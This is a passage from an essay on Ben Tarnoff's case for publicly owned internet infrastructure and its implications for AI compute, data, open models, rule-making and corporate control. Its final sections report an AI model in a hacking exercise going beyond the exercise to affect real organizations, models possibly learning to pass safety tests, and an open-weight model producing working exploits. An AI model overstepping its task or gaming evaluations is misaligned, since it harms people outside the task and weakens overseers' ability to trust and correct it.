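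Some people worry that a government that owns the cables will find it easier to spy on citizens or cut them off. Tarnoff says that the state has power over the network whoever owns it, and that what matters is how it uses that power. AT&T's record supports him. The company let the National Security Agency copy traffic passing through one of its buildings in San Francisco, as a former technician revealed in 2006. But this shows only that private ownership is poor protection, not that public ownership is equally safe. EPB reads electricity meters every fifteen minutes and also carries internet traffic, which together can reveal a good deal about who is at home and what they are doing. A public network therefore needs strict limits on what data it may keep and with whom it may share it.

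Cooperatives have a different weakness, which is low turnout in board elections. Tarnoff said in an interview (Hendrix, 2022) that rural electric cooperatives must hold these elections regularly to keep their federal tax exemption. Many of them now sell broadband. But the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which supports community networks, found in 2016 that turnout was below 10 percent in nearly three-quarters of electric cooperatives. If 800 members vote in a cooperative of 10,000, 401 of them can choose the board.

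Tarnoff calls elections the minimum that democracy requires, and he would have users help build and run the network, as they do in Detroit. The idea is attractive, but people who don't vote are unlikely to volunteer to install dishes. A better defense of cooperatives is that members who ignore elections in good years can still remove the board when prices jump, which Comcast's customers can't do.

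### What he would do about platforms

Tarnoff proposes no single replacement for the platforms, because Facebook, Uber and Amazon do such different things. He would weaken them by breaking them up, banning mergers and making them exchange data with competitors, and he would use public money to help people build alternatives. He doesn't want a publicly owned copy of Facebook, because its design would still shape what people do there.

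His most detailed proposal is for social media that works like email, where a Gmail user can write to a Yahoo user because both companies follow the same open protocol. Thousands of small communities could each run a server, set their own rules and still exchange messages. Mastodon, a free alternative to Twitter, already works this way. When Gab, a social network popular with the far right, moved to Mastodon's software, most other servers blocked it. Tarnoff likes the programmer Darius Kazemi's idea that every public library could run such a server for its cardholders, who could take complaints to someone at the library desk.

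He also relays a proposal for a public cloud, which might start by requiring Amazon Web Services to donate part of its capacity. The proposal applies Inouye's idea of a "public lane" to data centers.

Tarnoff wants workshops for designing new online services, modeled on the Technology Networks that London's left-wing council set up in the 1980s. At these five workshops, residents could use machine tools and get help from engineers. They designed wind turbines, electric bikes and equipment for disabled people. One workshop also started a campaign for warmer homes, after people there found that a better device couldn't solve every problem.

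### Would competition or regulation work better?

Many of the platforms' critics would rather break up the big companies and let smaller ones compete. Tarnoff supports this as a first step but doubts it would be enough. He told Hendrix that Facebook built its attention-seeking design while it was a young company competing for users, so a dozen Facebooks might behave just as badly. This argument is stronger for propaganda and privacy than for prices. In Chattanooga, Comcast and AT&T cut their prices when they had to compete, although the competitor was owned by the city.

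The breakups haven't happened. A federal judge found in 2024 that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, but in September 2025 he declined to make the company sell its Chrome browser. Two months later another judge rejected the government's case for separating Instagram and WhatsApp from Meta. Public ownership would surely meet at least as much resistance.

Tarnoff is harsher about regulation. Europe's privacy law lets people download their data from Facebook, but he objects that there is no comparable service to take it to. New York City's agreement with Verizon also fell short. Verizon promised in 2008 to run fiber past every household by 2014, but later said that passing a household didn't mean connecting it. The city sued because nearly a third of its 3.1 million households couldn't get the service. In 2020, however, Verizon settled and agreed to reach another 500,000 households,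 so the rules did work, though slowly and only after a lawsuit.

Tarnoff's own plan needs rules like these, because someone has to force Facebook to open its protocols and Amazon to give up part of its cloud. Maia objects that he relies on the state to solve a problem the state helped create. Tarnoff replies that popular movements would have to change the state as well. Bleyer-Simon likes the plan but finds it hard to see how it could happen, and Tarnoff's account of Inouye's defeat gives good reason for that doubt. There is still no mass movement to remake the internet. Tarnoff hopes that movements with other goals, such as climate justice, will take up his ideas when they have to deal with the internet.

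### How well do the alternatives work?

Even with political support, Tarnoff would have few successful alternatives to private platforms to cite. Mastodon reached about 2.5 million monthly users in late 2022, after Elon Musk bought Twitter, but had fewer than a million by 2025. Facebook has about three billion. Tarnoff admits that worker-owned alternatives to Uber also remain very limited.

He also had doubts about the design. In Reimagining the Internet's *Third Wave Internet with Ben Tarnoff*, recorded a year after the book came out, he said that Mastodon looks a lot like Twitter and that social media as a form "may itself be beyond saving." He didn't know what should replace it. He also saw that the resemblance helps, because people leaving Twitter can use Mastodon without learning an unfamiliar design. The platform half of his case is therefore mostly a proposal for experiments. Small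 public grants to many projects would be a sensible way to start, though most of the projects would probably fail.

The library idea leaves many questions unanswered. The United States has about 9,000 public libraries, or one for every 38,000 people. If a tenth of those people joined, the average library would have 3,800 users posting at all hours, and its staff would have to deal with harassment, spam and arguments over what to remove. Maia thinks the plan could work locally but doubts that it would scale. In Reimagining the Internet's *Ben Tarnoff Wants an Internet for the People*, host Ethan Zuckerman, who is building small social networks, relayed a warning he had often heard from the librarian Jessamyn West that libraries are short of money, that protesters already target them because they are among the last truly public places, and that their staff are exhausted.

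## What would public ownership or democratic control mean for governing AI?

The "Commons" issue came out almost two years before ChatGPT, so almost all of its implications for AI have to be inferred. Its arguments, and those of Tarnoff's book, apply best to computing power, because AI runs in the same kind of data centers as everything else online. They are harder to apply to how AI models behave, because a change of owner would not automatically change that behavior.

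### Tarnoff on AI

Tarnoff has written about AI mostly as something employers use on workers. *The Labor Theory of AI* (Tarnoff, 2025) reviews a book by the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli that traces AI back to nineteenth-century efforts to measure and divide up work. Employers have long used machines to automate and discipline labor. According to the essay's subtitle, AI may be new in that even its makers don't fully understand it. Tarnoff also observes that Silicon Valley makes its money from novelty, so it has to present each invention as one that will transform the human race. That is a fair account of the marketing, but it isn't evidence of how capable the models are.

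In an earlier essay, published in the Guardian in 2023, he wrote about Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. Weizenbaum came to think that people should never let computers make decisions that require judgment. Neurath had made much the same distinction between calculating and deciding.

In an email interview that touched on ChatGPT, Max Nelson of the New York Review of Books quoted Tarnoff's claim that "democratic decision-making can't take place" while firms that must put profit first control the internet. Applied to AI, this claim becomes an argument for public AI, meaning models or compute that the public funds or owns and can use and oversee. Jacobin's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice Problem in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the argument directly, concluding that whether AI systems liberate people or make them miserable "will depend on who controls their development and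 deployment."

### Compute

A few companies own most of the chips and data centers that train large models. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is the main training partner of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It also reports that AWS has deals to supply OpenAI with up to $100 billion of compute. Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, mostly for AI.

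Under public ownership, a government would own data centers and allocate their computing time by public criteria. The United States has a small program of this kind, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation started as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers whose proposals are accepted get time on government supercomputers or credits to spend with private cloud providers. The program had supported several hundred projects by late 2025. Companies donated much of the capacity, including $30 million worth from Nvidia and $20 million worth from Microsoft. This donated capacity is roughly the "public lane" that Senator Inouye wanted, except that the companies can withdraw it.

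California's version is still a plan. A 2025 law, SB 53, calls for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud that would preferably belong to the University of California. Three of the consortium's 14 seats go to labor organizations and three to groups such as consumer advocates, which is more say than NAIRR gives anyone outside research. The consortium is due to report by January 1, 2027. But the law provides no money, and its CalCompute provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them.

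The closest thing to a cooperative is Empire AI, a group of New York universities and research institutes that share a computing center in Buffalo. But its members are the institutions, not the people who work or study at them.

| Program | Budget | How long Amazon takes to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, as a federal task force proposed it in 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years | Under five days |
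| Empire AI, at its launch in 2024 | About $400 million | About 18 hours |
| NAIRR's operations center, as advertised in 2025 | Up to $35 million over five years | An hour and a half |
| Swiss AI Initiative | About 20 million francs over four years | About an hour |
| CalCompute | None in the law | – |

The comparison is rough because some of Amazon's spending has nothing to do with AI and the Swiss figure leaves out a supercomputer the country already had. Still, no plausible correction would close the gap. The European Union has announced a larger effort, a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each, but it intends to build them with private partners.

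A public computing program that depends on each year's budget also has trouble making long-term commitments. AWS's chief executive told Platformer that the company commits to land and power three to five years ahead, and that customers often sign up for capacity three to five years at a time. For now, public compute is big enough to let academics study AI and test what companies say about it, but too small to compete with those companies.

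### Data

Companies gather most of their training text from the open web without giving the people who wrote it a vote. A data commons would let those people vote on how their writing is used. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has built something close to this. In 2018 it asked people to record themselves reading phrases aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 of them produced some 310 hours of labeled speech. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It wouldn't sell them to outside companies, and its license requires that any use benefit Māori people.

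These rules protect only Te Hiku's own recordings. OpenAI trained Whisper, its speech model, on more than 1,000 hours of Māori audio from the web without needing Te Hiku's permission. A general chatbot also learns from the writing of many millions of people, who can't meet to agree on a license.

Opting out is a weaker right, but it works on a large scale. The public institutions behind the Swiss model Apertus checked which website owners now opt out of AI crawling, then removed their pages from older collections too, including pages copied before the owners objected.

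### Models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. In the Harvard guest lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes these from open-source models, which also come with the training data and code. The difference matters for public oversight because outsiders can't tell from the weights alone what a model was trained on.

Apertus is the clearest case of a publicly owned model. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing center released it in September 2025 with its weights, code and the means to rebuild its training data. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages. Training the larger version used up to 4,096 chips. A month after the release, a single AWS complex for Anthropic had nearly 500,000 chips, though each was somewhat less powerful. In its developers'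 own tests, Apertus performed about as well as the same-size version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which was already more than a year old.

The best open-weight models are much closer to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag by finding when a closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The comparison covers only models on public sale, and the companies may have had better unreleased ones.

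Other measurements give similar or larger gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen.

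None of this shows that public ownership can keep up, because Moonshot and Amazon are companies. Moonshot had a business reason to share. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July, it ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that releasing the weights lets other firms run the model on their own machines, which could spread it much further. Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist, has warned that a world of open-weight models could end in "full AI communism." That label fits poorly, because Moonshot decides what to build and when to share it. With K3.1 Pro, it sold access first and promised the weights twelve days later, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

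An open-weight model isn't a commons in the strict sense. Its users can copy it and change their copies, but they have no say in its future development. If Moonshot stopped releasing weights, users would still have K3.1 Pro, but it would fall behind newer models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects the long-term future of open models to depend more on economics than on ability, which suggests that releases could stop. Marin, a project that began at Stanford, is closer to a commons because it plans its training runs in public, where outsiders can propose and debate experiments.

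### Who writes the rules

Companies also decide how their models should behave. The best-known attempt to share this decision is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, ran in 2023. They recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, sex, income and region, and asked what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants could vote on each other's statements or add their own on Polis, an online platform. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

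Polis sorts people into groups by how they vote and then favors statements that every group likes. With two groups of equal size, a statement supported by 95 percent of one and 45 percent of the other scores 0.95 × 0.45, or about 0.43. A statement supported by 70 percent of each group scores 0.49. Both have 70 percent support overall, but the second ranks higher because it divides people less.

Anthropic turned the leading statements into a constitution, a written list of principles. It then trained one small model on this list and another on a list written by its own staff. In this kind of training, a model criticizes and rewrites its answers in light of the principles. A model then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and these judgments are used for further training.

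The two lists of rules overlapped by about half. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public's rules showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. This is good evidence that ordinary people can write usable rules without making a model worse.

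It is weaker evidence for democratic control. Anthropic and its partner chose the participants, filtered the statements and decided how to turn them into training material. The scoring also left out the hardest questions, where the groups disagreed. It excluded a statement that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that it should do roughly the reverse. Benanav's decision protocols are meant for that kind of conflict.

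Little of the experiment reached Anthropic's products. In March 2024 the company added one principle from it, on disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which its staff had written with comments from outside experts. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people around the world in 2025 and changed its rules for models in a few places. Both companies consulted outsiders but made the final decisions themselves.

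Binding votes can also fail because too few people take part. Facebook used to let its users vote on changes to its policies, but the result counted only if 30 percent of them voted. In December 2012, 88 percent of about 669,000 voters opposed a set of changes that included abolishing the votes. Turnout was less than 1 percent, so Facebook went ahead. A random sample like the one in 2023 avoids the turnout problem, and a public owner could make such a panel's decisions binding, though nobody has yet done that for a major model.

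### Who controls Anthropic

Under the share structure in Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares on the stock market, the company's seven founders hold a majority of the vote. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock, only one of which is open to the public. That class carries at most 49.9 percent of the vote, however many shares exist. The founders hold a single share, through a company, that carries the other 50.1 percent. Anthropic warns in the filing that public shareholders generally can't affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote."

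Another single share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its mission of benefiting humanity. Its trustees elect four of the seven directors and, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), choose their own successors. Employees have a limited say over one specific director among the four. If the trust appoints that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and put the matter to a staff vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch.

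At most twelve people, seven founders and five trustees, therefore control nearly every seat. Amazon and Google own stock without votes, although Amazon's data centers presumably give it some influence. The company's Public Benefit Fund holds about 5 percent of the shares, also without votes. The users who pay for Claude and the people whose writing trained it have no votes.

### Would a public owner race less?

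The strongest safety argument for public ownership is that a public laboratory could wait to release a model, while companies race to release theirs. Companies need revenue to pay for compute, and they get it by releasing better models before their competitors do.

Anthropic is a useful test because its shareholders have unusually little power. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes are meant to shield them from outside pressure. The company's trust could already choose most of the board. Yet Anthropic is developing its AI twice as fast as last year while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slowdown, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

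*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's defense in full. Anthropic wants to show that companies can build AI responsibly, and Amodei says the example has much more force if the company is at the frontier. He also lists sacrifices, such as delaying a model and supporting regulation when that was unpopular. Critics reply that the company has dropped its commitment to stop on its own if it can't show that its models are safe enough. Either way, the pressure seems to come more from competitors and the cost of compute than from shareholders' votes. Public money would remove the pressure from compute costs but not from competitors.

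Governments compete with each other, just as companies do. Governments owned the weapons in the nuclear arms race, and by 1986 they had stockpiled about 70,000 warheads. A government that thinks AI will decide the next war has at least as much reason to develop it quickly as a company that wants to sell subscriptions.

Supporters of public AI have two good answers. The first is that governments can sign treaties, and they have since cut their nuclear warheads to about 12,000. The second is that a public model can be useful without winning a race. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for a public option alongside the companies' products, which would give people something to compare them with. Chattanooga's network did this for broadband, but it was faster than its competitors when it started, and Apertus doesn't have that kind of advantage.

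### Open release can't be undone

A city can correct a mistake with its broadband network, but nobody can take back a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them, and anyone with a copy can remove the model's safeguards. Models with public weights can already help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report in which one such model, GLM 5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

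Defenders of open release reply that security teams can use the same models, and that keeping weights secret delays the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months. They have a point, but a few months may be long enough to repair the most important software. Under public ownership, a government could take a middle course and let approved researchers study a model's weights on public computers without publishing the weights, as some statistical offices already do with confidential data. This would give up the freedom to copy and change things without asking, which is part of the commons idea.

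### No owner can yet guarantee what a model does

Even if a public body owned a powerful model and people chose its rules in a fair vote, the model might not follow them. Training rewards behavior that looks right to whoever or whatever grades it, which isn't always the behavior people want.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The main reason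 for thinking the risk is low will weaken as models become more capable, whoever owns them.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behavior, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the tests. Better methods may be developed.

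A government institute with no product to sell and no shareholders has already run into the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

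Supporters of public AI can fairly answer that ownership affects how much everyone else can find out. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but removed nothing from it. However, it removed most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because it might have helped competitors. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Readers can't check all of the reasoning behind that review.

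A public laboratory would have fewer trade secrets to protect, though a military one would have many secrets of other kinds. The British institute published its own account of the incident in August and no longer enables internet access by default for these tests.
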